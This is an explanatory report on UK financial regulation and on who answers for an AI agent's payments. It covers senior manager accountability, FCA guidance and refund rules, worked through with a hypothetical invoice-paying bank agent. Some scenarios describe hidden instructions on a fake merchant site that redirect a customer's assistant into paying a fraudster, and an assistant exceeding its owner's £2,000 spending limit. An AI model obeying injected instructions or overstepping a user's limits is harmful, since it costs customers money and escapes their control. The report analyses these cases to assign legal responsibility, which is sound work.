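# Who Answers for an AI Agent's Transactions in a Regulated Financial Firm

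## Personal accountability in finance and what an agent changes

In the United Kingdom, a financial firm that breaks its regulators' rules can face a penalty, and so can the individual who ran the part of the firm where the breach happened. Individual penalties come mainly from the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), which makes named people in banks, insurers and investment firms accountable for defined areas of the business. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and markets, runs the regime with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

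The regime was written with human bankers in mind. Firms have since started to use AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, sometimes including steps that move money. When an agent pays the wrong account, a person in the firm still has to answer for it, but identifying that person takes more care than it did when a clerk made the payment.

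### Why the UK made named people answerable

Several large British banks failed or needed public money in 2008, and hardly any of the people who had run them faced a regulatory penalty. At HBOS, the usual example, the Financial Services Authority fined one executive, Peter Cummings, £500,000 in 2012, and no other executive ever paid a fine for the collapse. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the way banks shared out responsibility had made this outcome likely. Decisions went through committees, and a senior banker could often say that a matter had belonged to several people, or that nobody had mentioned it. Regulators had approved individuals before the crisis too, but without a clear record of what each one was responsible for.

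Parliament legislated later that year. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) says so much detail was put into statute because confidence in the oversight of the industry was low after the crisis. The regime took effect in March 2016 for banks, building societies, credit unions and the largest investment firms. It was extended to insurers in December 2018 and to most other FCA-authorised firms in December 2019. Neither extension covered companies that hold only a payment or e-money licence. This gap matters because making payments is one of the first things a firm might want an agent to do.

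Senior managers are at the top of the regime. Each holds at least one senior management function (SMF), a numbered role such as SMF24, the head of operations. A regulator must approve them before they take up the role. Each also has a statement of responsibilities, which records what they are accountable for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the senior manager if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

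Certified staff rank below them and do jobs that could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The firm, not a regulator, must judge these people fit and proper, give them a certificate and repeat the assessment every year. Conduct rules apply to nearly everyone in the firm except people in ancillary jobs like catering. These rules set basic standards, such as acting with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence.

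The conduct rules bind a clerk who pays invoices but not the software that replaces the clerk, and nobody can certify an agent as fit and proper. So when a bank gives the clerk's work to an agent, the clerk's personal duty is lost, and more responsibility falls on whoever chose the agent, set its limits and was supposed to monitor it.

The UK government plans to loosen the regime. In April 2026 it announced that it would take the certification rules out of primary legislation, let firms make some senior appointments by notifying the regulators instead of seeking their approval, and repeal the statutory detail on statements of responsibilities so that the regulators can set their own requirements. It wants to work with the FCA and PRA to halve the regime's administrative burden. The changes need an Act of Parliament, which the government promised only "as soon as parliamentary time allows".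 They would not remove anybody's accountability, and a senior manager appointed by notification would carry the same duties as one whom a regulator had approved. Some firms and trade bodies warned the government that cutting the number of functions too far could leave gaps or overload the people holding the remaining ones.

### Four questions about one bad payment

Discussions of responsibility for AI tend to conflate four questions: whether the firm is liable, whether an individual is accountable, who compensates the customer, and whether anyone committed a crime. A hypothetical example helps to separate them. A mid-sized UK bank uses an agent, built on an outside company's language model, to read business customers' invoices and pay them from the customers' accounts. The agent makes 4,000 payments in an eight-hour day, averaging £1,500, and payments up to £10,000 need no human approval.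 That is £6 million a day, with a payment about every seven seconds.

Now suppose that forged invoices fool the agent and it sends 60 average-sized payments to a fraudster before anyone notices. The loss is £90,000. At its normal pace, the agent sends that many payments in about seven minutes.

The bank's own liability depends on what it did and promised. Even if no member of staff was at fault, a regulator can penalise the bank for controls that fell short of the rules, and its customers may have a claim under their contracts or payments law.

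Individual accountability depends on the person's own conduct. If a bank breaks a rule but the senior manager for that area did everything that could reasonably be expected, only the bank pays a penalty. A more junior employee, meanwhile, may have broken a conduct rule by ignoring an alert, even if the bank's systems were sound.

The customers want their £90,000, and a fine does not help them because most of the money goes to the Treasury. They have to claim it from the bank, first by complaining, then through the Financial Ombudsman Service if their business is small enough to qualify, or through the courts. The bank might later try to recover some of the money from the company that supplied the model, but that would be a contract dispute between the two companies.

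The fraudster has committed a crime. Whether the bank or its staff have also committed one depends on the offence, and many offences require a guilty state of mind. For example, the 2013 legislation behind the SM&CR made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to take a decision that causes a bank to fail, but only if the manager knew of the risk and behaved far below the standard expected. That is much harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable steps. It may be harder still when AI is involved, and *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, treats causation and the mental element as separate problems.

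"The agent did it" does not answer any of the four. Legal personality means being able to sue, be sued and hold duties, and only humans and bodies such as companies have it. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes the Law Commission's view that AI systems "can neither be sued or prosecuted". The commission raised the possibility of granting legal personality to very advanced systems, but acknowledged that this would be a large departure. Under current law, only the firm that deployed the agent can count as the author of its payment.

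The word "agent" may mislead here, because in law an agent is ordinarily a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf and can owe duties of its own, which software cannot. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed. This small Canadian case does not bind British courts, but a bank seems unlikely to do better with the same argument. Buying in the model does not shift responsibility either. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, assumes that firms stay responsible for services they provide through other companies' models.

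### What counts as an agent, and how much it does alone

Plenty of software moves money without being an agent, such as a standing order or a program that pays every invoice from an approved list on its due date. Someone has specified in advance exactly what this software will do. Mills complains that vendors now call such older rules-based systems "agentic", and reserves the term for systems that work out their own approach to a task, choose their own tools and decide when to ask a person. The invented bank's agent meets this definition because it works out which figure on an invoice is the total, which account to pay and whether anything looks odd enough to query, without a written rule for each invoice layout.

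Agents differ in how much they do before a person gets involved. Mills describes this with a five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay by Feng and colleagues published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Each level is named for the human's role, which shrinks as the numbers rise. The payment examples below are invented.

| Level | The human's role | Division of work, following Mills | A payment example |
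|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | AI helps on demand | A clerk asks the software to find the amount and account number on an invoice, then keys in the payment |
| 2 | Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | The software drafts the week's payments; the clerk edits the list, and each of them submits part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | AI leads, human gives guidance | The software plans the payments and asks whether to chase early-payment discounts or hold on to cash |
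| 4 | Approver | AI acts, human signs off key steps | The software pays routine invoices and stops for approval when one is unusually large |
| 5 | Observer | AI executes, human monitors | The software pays everything within limits set beforehand; a person reads the log |

The Mills Review describes Level 3 in two different ways. In the executive summary, the AI "compares options and recommends, while the human decides", which makes the software sound like the consultant. In the fuller explanation a few pages later, the human is the consultant and "gives guidance", and the diagram beside it shows the AI leading. A person decides whether a payment is made under the first description, but under the second may only have given useful guidance on priorities before leaving the payment to the software.

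The second reading is better because it matches the original essay, and later summaries mostly follow it. The law firm HSF Kramer describes a human providing guidance while the AI leads. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of companies' in-house agents, also takes its levels from Feng and colleagues. It too has the agent lead and consult the user for expertise and preferences. Berchem, in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, adds that a user at this level may lose the ability to take over from the agent or edit its output.

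The confusion may come from an older scale by Morris and colleagues, in which "consultant" does mean the AI, which contributes only when a human calls on it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, sets out both scales. A bank that records its agent as "consultant" should also record what the agent can complete without anyone's agreement, since a reader could think the label refers to either the AI or the human.

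A smaller mismatch occurs at the top level. As Berchem describes the essay's level 5, the observer can only watch the agent and switch it off. Mills gives the observer a less extreme role, monitoring a system that works within boundaries someone set in advance.

The essay also argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. The same language model could help a clerk read an invoice or could pay 4,000 invoices unaided. Someone at the bank chose between those uses, and the SM&CR was designed to hold individuals accountable for that kind of choice.

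### How far UK firms had let agents act by late 2026

The best evidence is the fourth survey in a series by the Bank of England and the FCA, which the Bank published on 26 October 2026 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 completed the full version, which had the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

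Most of these agents do not do very much alone. The categories overlap, since one firm can run several kinds:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms answering the full survey |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

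Two per cent of 105 firms is about two. DIGIT found that no more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the coming year, for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes. Use was higher for automated messages to customers, at 16%, or 34% including planned deployments.

The sample is small and the firms were describing themselves, so the exact percentages are only moderately reliable. Firms probably also define "agent" differently. A separate survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*, put the share of finance firms using agentic AI at 52%. But the gap between 80% and 2% is too wide to be explained by differing definitions, and it fits what large firms have told reporters. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网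 that relays a Financial Times story from November, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades.

In December 2025, the retail banks NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials of agentic AI with the public, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that the regulator would use the senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing.

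Dependence on suppliers has grown faster than autonomy. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material in the 2026 survey, up from 35% two years earlier. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the outside systems they use, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. The invented bank, which uses a language model from an outside supplier, is typical in this respect.

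### Where the invented agent sits

The invented bank is ahead of nearly every firm in the survey because it lets an agent pay people. Its place on the spectrum depends on the size of the payment. Above £10,000, the agent must wait for a person, which is level 4. Below that, it pays and a person can look at the log afterwards, which is level 5 as Mills describes it. Feng and colleagues would probably put the whole system at level 4, because in their scheme the approver can set the conditions for approval before the agent starts work, and a £10,000 limit is such a condition.

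The label "approver" would be misleading on an ordinary day, though. The day's 4,000 payments total £6 million, so fewer than 600 can be larger than £10,000, and the other 3,400 or more go out before anyone has looked at them. Checking all 4,000 at two minutes each would occupy about 17 people for a full eight-hour day, leaving the bank little reason to have replaced its clerks. Banking Exchange quotes Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, as saying that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic".

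The scale also does not specify which human it describes. Mills applies it to both a firm's staff and its customers, whose levels could easily differ here. A customer who handed over her invoices in March and has not thought about them since is an observer at most, while the bank employee who signs off the large payments is an approver. A bank that writes "level 4" in its records therefore needs to record whose level it is.

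## Establishing whose agent it is and which of its actions are regulated

The invented bank's invoice agent is a firm's agent. The bank deployed it, so the bank answers for what it does. Customers can also have their own agents. Suppose a bakery owner who banks there subscribes to a technology company's assistant, connects it to her business account and tells it to keep her stocked with flour. That assistant is a customer's agent. The bank did not choose it and may not know it exists, but has to decide whether to obey when it sends a payment instruction.

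It is usually obvious who an agent belongs to. It is harder to tell when one company builds an assistant and another offers it under its own name, or when a bank lists an assistant in its app but doesn't run it. In these cases, who agreed terms with the customer for the agent's work and who can change its limits are better guides than the logo on the screen. A bank that sets the limits and can switch the agent off would struggle to argue that the agent belongs to someone else.

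### Sorting an agent's actions

The UK has no specific permission for running an AI agent. Parliament defined the activities that need a regulator's authorisation by what a business does, whatever technology it uses. The boundary around these activities is called the regulatory perimeter. The company, not the software, holds the permission. Someone therefore has to list an agent's actions before deciding whether it is inside the perimeter.

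That list should start from the systems the agent can reach, because product descriptions tend to cover only what the agent is meant to do. If the agent has a working connection to the payments system, the list should include initiating payments, even if its instructions are only to draft them. The table lists the main permissions under UK law in simplified form.

| Action | When it may need permission | Permission | Who must hold it |
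|---|---|---|---|
| Providing information | General explanations usually need none. Gathering data from a customer's accounts at other firms does, and promoting an investment may need an authorised firm's approval | Account information services | The company offering the service |
| Advising | Recommending a particular investment, pension or mortgage to a particular person | Advising on investments or on mortgages | The company giving the advice |
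| Arranging credit | Introducing a borrower to a lender | Credit broking; the lender needs its own permission to lend | The introducer and the lender |
| Initiating a payment | Ordering a payment from an account that another firm holds | Payment initiation services; a bank paying from its own customers' accounts relies on its authorisation as a bank | The company offering the agent, or the bank |
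| Trading | Buying or selling investments for a customer, or choosing what to buy | Dealing or arranging; managing investments if the agent has discretion | The company offering the service |

The invented bank's agent initiates payments from accounts the bank holds, and the bank's existing authorisation covers this. If the bank later lets the agent offer an overdraft whenever a customer is short of cash, the agent will have moved into lending. Consumer credit regulation generally covers a business loan of up to £25,000 to a sole trader, but it does not cover most lending to limited companies. The bakery's position would depend on whether its owner had set up a company.

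Products gain regulated functions often enough that a single assessment at launch is not much use. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes an application that at first only presents financial information and later gains functions that need authorisation. It is sensible to repeat the assessment whenever someone connects the agent to a new system.

The advice row is the hardest to apply. A language model that knows a customer's salary, debts and age can produce something very like a personal recommendation even if nobody designed it to. Since 2026, UK firms with the right permission have been able to offer "targeted support", meaning suggestions designed for a group of customers in similar circumstances. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Mills Review, notes that general-purpose models may go further than targeted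 support allows while their providers stay outside the regulatory perimeter. Regulated firms complain that they cannot offer help this personal.

### What the FCA told firms in November 2026

The main official statement on these questions is the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page published on 24 November for regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA welcomed agents as a way to widen access to financial tools. It also warned that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026), making it less clear what protections consumers receive. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond providing information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment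 decisions at speed and scale.

The FCA restated existing law for regulated firms. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. They must also consider whether their own platforms and those of their commercial partners could withstand disruption. The FCA pointed to the Consumer Duty, its rule that firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, inform them properly and help them pursue their financial objectives. For payment services, this duty protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so it would cover the bakery but not the invented bank's larger customers.

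The passage on customers' agents is newer and consists mostly of questions. The FCA expects firms to work out how they will know when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities accepting them might create. It leaves the answers to each firm, so a bank may refuse such payments or accept them on conditions, but it would be unwise to let them through without first deciding whether to accept them.

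The FCA told technology providers that calling themselves by that name does not remove the need for authorisation, and added that Parliament, not the regulator, sets the boundary of regulation. Albu lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation. The FCA acknowledged that the questions are complex when a language model relies on personal context. It wants AI providers to state clearly and consistently the limits of the financial information their models generate, and to back those disclaimers with safeguards in the product. It said it would use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation.

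The FCA plans to keep updating the page and assessing agent services as they change, and to hold an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology providers and policymakers. O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* on 30 November that the regulator had also outlined good and poor practice for firms and said that agents need clear limits.

The FCA had already taken a joint position with the competition, data protection and communications regulators, the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual users, and describes each regulator's work on them. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers, setting out what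 they expect of companies bringing such agents to market (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), a blog post urging the government to take its own position, quotes the regulators' complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open", which suggests they have been learning about some products late.

Neither the FCA's page nor the joint statement appears to settle who bears the loss when an agent's payment goes wrong. In research for the Mills Review, 67% of consumers expressed high concern about a lack of protection if something went wrong with AI in financial services.

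### Two refund rules written for human payers

Under regulation 67 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form and by the procedure agreed with the bank. If the payment was not authorised, regulation 76 requires the bank to refund it.

For years this left out customers whom a fraudster had talked into sending money, because they had authorised the payment themselves. The industry calls this authorised push payment fraud. On 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator made reimbursement compulsory for victims who pay by UK bank transfer. Card payments have separate protections. The table shows the limits the regulator set at launch, beside the older rule for unauthorised payments.

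| | Payment the customer did not authorise | Bank transfer a fraudster tricked the customer into making |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Any customer | Individuals, micro-enterprises (fewer than ten staff, and turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million) and charities with income under £1 million |
| Maximum refund | None | £85,000 per claim |
| Deduction | Up to £35, if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login | Up to £100, but nothing for vulnerable customers |
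| Bank's deadline | End of the next business day after it learns of the payment | Five business days, or up to 35 if it needs more information |
| Customer's deadline | 13 months | 13 months |
| What defeats a claim | The customer's own fraud, or gross negligence with security details | The customer's own fraud, or gross negligence in taking care |
| Who pays | The customer's bank | The sending and receiving banks, half each |

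Both rules assume that a person either approved a payment or did not. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, an article by the law firm Ashfords, explains why this assumption fits AI agents badly. Customers normally consent to an identifiable payment or a familiar recurring one, but they may authorize an agent to make a whole category of future decisions. The customer states a goal, such as avoiding late fees, and the agent chooses the payments.

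### The bank's agent pays the wrong payee

Suppose the bakery also uses the bank's invoice service. Its owner uploads a genuine invoice from her flour supplier, the bank's agent misreads one digit of the account number, and £1,500 goes to a stranger. She had agreed to a series of payments to the suppliers on her invoices. This payment was not one of them, so she has a strong claim that she never authorised it.

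The bank has two possible replies. The first is that she consented to any payment the agent made based on its reading of her invoices, including mistaken ones. The regulations stop a bank from contracting out of the refund duty, but they let it agree with the customer how she gives consent, and a broadly drafted clause might make it hard to tell which of these the bank is doing. I would not expect a court to interpret such a clause generously for the bank, but nobody can be sure until one has ruled.

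The bank could also point to regulation 90, under which it is not liable for paying a wrong account number supplied by the customer and need only make reasonable efforts to recover the money. That defence works against a customer who mistyped the number in an app, but here the supplier printed the right number and the bank's own software got it wrong. The bank's position would be much better if the supplier had printed the wrong number. To tell these situations apart later, the bank needs to keep both the original invoice and the number the agent extracted from it.

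Forged invoices are harder. In the earlier example, the agent read 60 forgeries correctly and sent £90,000 to a fraudster. If the bakery's owner fell for the forgeries and uploaded them herself, she looks like an ordinary victim of push payment fraud. If the fraudster slipped them into an inbox that the agent monitors, she can argue that the payments were unauthorised because she never put the invoices forward for payment.

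The classification affects how much she gets back and who pays. Suppose all 60 payments left her account and the bank treats them as one claim. If they were unauthorised, the bank owes her the full £90,000. If they were push payment fraud, she can recover at most £85,000 and the receiving bank contributes half, so her own bank pays at most £42,500. Her bank would therefore save at least £47,500 by classifying the loss as push payment fraud, which is a good reason for someone other than the agent's business owner to decide.

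A larger company could not use the push payment scheme. It keeps the right to a refund of unauthorised payments, but the regulations allow the company and its bank to agree different terms on some related matters, including the rule that the bank must prove it authenticated the payment.

### A customer's agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the owner uses the assistant she chose herself and tells it to spend up to £2,000 on flour. It finds a bulk discount and pays £6,000 to a real merchant. There is no fraudster, so the push payment scheme does not apply, and the outcome depends on whether she authorised the payment.

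Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons says the core issue with agents' payments is deciding when a payment exceeds the payer's authority, either because the model made something up or because it pursued its goal too freely. In a May 2026 briefing, Freshfields (2026) found no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit, and looked to the push payment rules for an analogy.

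Much should depend on where she set the limit. If she agreed the £2,000 limit with her bank, the bank let through a payment outside the agreed procedure and will find it hard to avoid refunding her. If she told only the assistant, the bank received a valid instruction through a channel she had opened and could not have known about the limit. When a human agent exceeds a customer's authority, the bank can generally rely on the agent's apparent authority unless it has reason to suspect a problem, a principle the Supreme Court discussed in *Philipp v Barclays* in 2023. A court would have to extend that principle to software by analogy.

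Business Quarter reports that the FCA's separate consumer guidance describes both approving each transaction and letting an agent act within preset limits. A limit the bank enforces gives the customer much better evidence than one she typed into a chat window.

Agents also complicate authentication. For most electronic payments, UK rules require "strong customer authentication", which Pinsent Masons explains as at least two independent elements out of something the customer knows, something she has and something she is. An agent has no fingerprint to provide as the last of these. Tilbury, of the same firm, asks whether the bank should authenticate the customer or the authority she has delegated. For a remote payment, the standard procedure also ties the customer's approval to a specific amount and payee, so she cannot approve a purchase before her agent has chosen it. The bank can ask her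 to confirm each payment, or it can look for an exemption, such as the one for payees she has already marked as trusted.

Under regulation 75, a record that someone used the right credentials may not be enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. The bank may argue that she was grossly negligent in giving her password to an assistant. That argument is weaker if the assistant's provider is an authorised payment initiation company, because the law provides for customers to use such companies. In that case, the bank refunds an unauthorised payment first and can then recover the money from the provider if the provider was at fault. The bank has no such statutory claim against a provider that is not authorised.

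Banks that cannot tell who would bear a loss tend to be cautious. The Mills Review predicted that they would demand a human's confirmation at every step, which would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. In October, *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that large American banks had gone further and were restricting agents' access to customer accounts. In the UK, Mills recommended a shared framework for authorising and identifying agents, and *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the FCA plans one covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. If that framework included a standard way to tell the bank about a customer's limit, most disputes like the bakery's could be settled by checking the record.

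### A fraudster deceives a customer's agent

Suppose instead that a fraudster sets up a website for a fake flour merchant and hides instructions on it that only software will read. The assistant follows them and sends £1,500 by bank transfer, without the owner ever seeing the site.

The push payment scheme covers fraud that manipulates, deceives or persuades a consumer into transferring money, and "consumer" here includes a micro-enterprise like the bakery. But the fraudster deceived a piece of software. There are three ways to read this:

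- The assistant is the owner's tool, so deceiving it amounts to deceiving her. She recovers £1,400 if the bank deducts the full £100.
- She never consented to pay a sham merchant, so the payment was unauthorised. She recovers the whole £1,500.
- She authorised the assistant's payments in general, and nobody deceived a person. She recovers nothing under either rule, though she could still complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides cases on what is fair and reasonable.

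The first reading seems the most sensible. The second would give a customer who delegated a purchase more protection than someone who fell for the same website in person. The third would strip her of protection just because she had delegated, and would give fraudsters a strong reason to target agents. But the first reading still leaves a problem, because a customer can lose her claim by ignoring her bank's warnings through gross negligence, and it is unclear whether she has ignored a warning shown on a screen that only her agent reads.

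UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, argues against premature rules on agents and wants any intervention to target "specific points of genuine uncertainty". This is one such point, and short guidance could settle it.

### A provider with no senior manager

In the last two cases, the company that built the assistant may be both the most at fault and the hardest to hold to account. If it offers a general-purpose model and does not carry on a regulated activity, it is outside the regulatory perimeter. It has no FCA-approved senior manager or statement of responsibilities, and its executives are not subject to the duty of responsibility. The customer may have a claim under contract or consumer law, but the FCA has no senior manager to question about whether they took reasonable steps.

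Mills thought the activity-based perimeter broadly sound and did not recommend extending it immediately. Mills asked the FCA to examine, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what that means for competition and consumer harm. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* lists three possible results: the FCA could amend its guidance, recommend that the government move the perimeter, or leave things as they are. The review was published on 6 July 2026, so the six months end on 6 January 2027. The FCA does not appear to have published a result by early December.

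Existing powers cover part of the gap. A company that carries on a regulated activity without authorisation commits a crime, and its officers can be guilty too if they consented to the offence or it resulted from their neglect. This helps only once the company has committed the offence. The government can also designate a technology company as a "critical third party", which gives the financial regulators powers over the services it supplies to financial firms. The bakery's assistant serves a bakery, not a financial firm, so designation would probably not cover it. Mills suggested asking the government to strengthen these powers.

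Even inside the perimeter, the provider would not necessarily have a senior manager either. If its only regulated activity is initiating payments, it needs only a payment licence, which leaves it outside the SM&CR. The FCA would check that its directors were reputable and competent, but could not penalise one of them under the duty of responsibility. A company whose agent recommends investment funds would generally need a permission that would make it subject to the SM&CR. So, as the rules stand, individuals can be more accountable for an agent that gives advice than for one that initiates payments.

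The bank's senior managers are therefore the only senior managers in the chain for the bakery's payments. Although they did not choose the assistant or set its limits, they decided whether the bank would accept its instructions, and the FCA has now told firms to make that decision deliberately.

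## Naming the senior manager who answers for the agent

A mid-sized bank may have ten or more senior managers, and at least five of them could arguably be responsible for the hypothetical invoice agent. UK rules let the bank choose which one, but it must record its choice and assign a senior manager to every part of its business. The rules also define the roles closely enough to make some choices hard to defend.

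### How a bank divides up responsibility

Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's guidance for banks, *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), every senior management function includes a responsibility by definition. The head of internal audit, for example, answers for internal audit even if the bank assigns that person nothing else. A bank must have a chief executive (SMF1), a chief finance officer (SMF2) and a chair (SMF9), and they must be three different people. It generally needs approval for other functions only if somebody performs them.

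The regulators also list specific duties, called prescribed responsibilities, that a senior manager must hold. The PRA lists 30, though not every bank needs them all, and the FCA adds two more, for financial crime and client assets. None is about AI, but the two most relevant to the agent are the FCA's for financial crime and the PRA's for meeting its outsourcing rules, which may cover the contract for the language model.

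The list omits much of what a bank does, including ordinary payments. The FCA's *SYSC 26 Senior managers and certification regime*, a chapter of its rulebook, covers the rest. A firm must always have at least one senior manager with "overall responsibility" for each of its activities, business areas and management functions. That person has ultimate responsibility for the area under the board and the chief executive, and briefs the board on it directly, but doesn't have to run it day to day. If a head of sales reports to an executive director who reports to the board, the director has overall responsibility for sales. Someone who has overall responsibility for an area and holds no other senior management function needs approval as SMF18, "other overall responsibility".

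The rule exempts anything that certain other senior managers, including the head of operations (SMF24), already manage as part of their function. This is sensible, but it can easily leave an agent with no senior manager who answers for it. The head of payments may regard the agent as technology while the head of operations regards it as payments, and each can cite a rule to support that view.

The firm records the result in the senior managers' statements of responsibilities and in a management responsibilities map, which shows how the statements fit together. Under the FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime*, the map must include names, reporting lines, any responsibilities that people share or divide, and lines of responsibility to outside companies. It should also show that there are no gaps. A small, simple firm may need only one sheet of paper for its map.

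Not every firm has all of these. The table compares banks with firms that only the FCA supervises. The FCA sorts those firms mainly into "enhanced" firms, which are the largest or most complex, and "core" firms. Larger insurers are dual-regulated, like banks, and follow much the same pattern.

| | Banks | Enhanced firms | Core firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of responsibilities for each senior manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
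| Prescribed responsibilities | Yes; nine from the PRA's list if assets are £250 million or less | Yes | A short list, including financial crime |
| Head of operations function (SMF24) | Yes, if someone performs it | Yes, if someone performs it | No |
| Overall responsibility for every area | Yes | Yes | No |
| Responsibilities map | Yes | Yes | No |
| Handover rules | Yes | Yes | No |

A core investment firm could therefore run a trading agent without being required to assign responsibility for that part of its business explicitly. According to the FCA, unallocated responsibilities fall to the chief executive.

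### Five candidates for the invoice agent

Suppose that the invented bank has £8 billion of assets and that its head of payments reports directly to the board.

The head of payments is the strongest candidate to answer for the agent. This person decided to replace the clerks, chooses which customers get the service, sets the £10,000 limit and takes credit for the savings. If the agent starts misreading invoices, the head of payments can give the work back to people. This person would hold SMF18, because the PRA reserves SMF6, head of a key business area, for areas with at least £10 billion of assets and more than a fifth of revenue.

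One objection is that a manager whose bonus depends on volume has a reason to raise the limit, and may know little about how language models fail. The manager may also be too junior to hold overall responsibility. If the head of payments reported to a director of business banking who took payments matters to the board, the director would hold it. Under PRA rules, someone who holds only SMF18 at a bank cannot take a prescribed responsibility, so another senior manager has to answer for outsourcing.

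The head of operations (SMF24) is the obvious alternative. The role covers a firm's "internal operations and technology", and the PRA counts data processing and decision support as technology. The PRA says the role may also cover cybersecurity, outsourcing and vendor management. The head of operations probably understands the agent better than any other senior manager and controls its access to the payments system.

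But almost everything a bank does now runs on software. If automating a task made the head of operations responsible for it, that person would gradually become answerable for payments, lending and complaints, while the managers making the commercial decisions answered for less. The FCA warns firms against giving one person more responsibility than they can manage effectively. The head of operations may also have had no say in the £10,000 limit, which is a judgement about how much customer money to risk for speed.

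The PRA requires the chief risk officer (SMF4) to be independent, with distinct responsibility for risk management. This officer may have the best staff for testing the model, but would be checking their own work if they also ran the agent. If they only oversaw the agent, they would not have overall responsibility for it, because the FCA excludes people who merely provide oversight. A less complex bank may give the risk function to another senior person, but only if there is no conflict of interest.

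The head of compliance (SMF16) is also a poor choice to answer for the agent's payments, even though this person knows the payment rules and may spot a breach before anyone in the business does. Compliance should advise on the agent and monitor it, and its head answers for failures in that work. If the same person were also responsible for the payments, nobody independent would be left to report the ones that broke the rules. The nominated officer (SMF17) has a separate job, deciding which suspicions of money laundering to report.

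The chief executive can settle a dispute between payments and operations, and in a very small bank may be the only realistic choice. In a larger bank, a chief executive who answers for the agent will probably know little about it. The FCA wrote its overall responsibility rules partly to stop responsibilities from falling to the chief executive by default. If someone else answers for the agent, the chief executive is still responsible for managing that person's performance.

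The invented bank should name the head of payments to answer for the agent and the head of operations to answer for the technology. The table shows how that choice applies to some things that could go wrong.

| What went wrong | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The £10,000 limit was too high for the checks behind it | Head of payments |
| Staff ignored a growing pile of queries from customers | Head of payments |
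| An untested software update changed how the agent reads account numbers | Head of operations |
| The supplier replaced the language model and nobody at the bank noticed | Whoever holds the outsourcing responsibility, here the head of operations |
| The risk team never challenged the case for launching the agent | Chief risk officer |
| Compliance found a breach and told nobody | Head of compliance |
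| Payments and operations each thought the other was monitoring the agent | Both of them, and perhaps the chief executive |

### Dividing the agent or sharing it

Under this arrangement, each manager answers for a different part of the agent. The bank could instead make both jointly responsible for the whole agent, and each would then be fully accountable for it.

The PRA gives the example of two people who jointly run a wholesale banking division, one concentrating on shares and the other on bonds and currencies. If a breach occurs on the shares side, the PRA may ask both to show that they took reasonable steps, though it can take account of who concentrated on what. Joint responsibility makes it harder for a problem to end up outside both people's remits, but each may assume the other is watching. The FCA's general position is that firms should not make people jointly responsible unless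 they can justify it.

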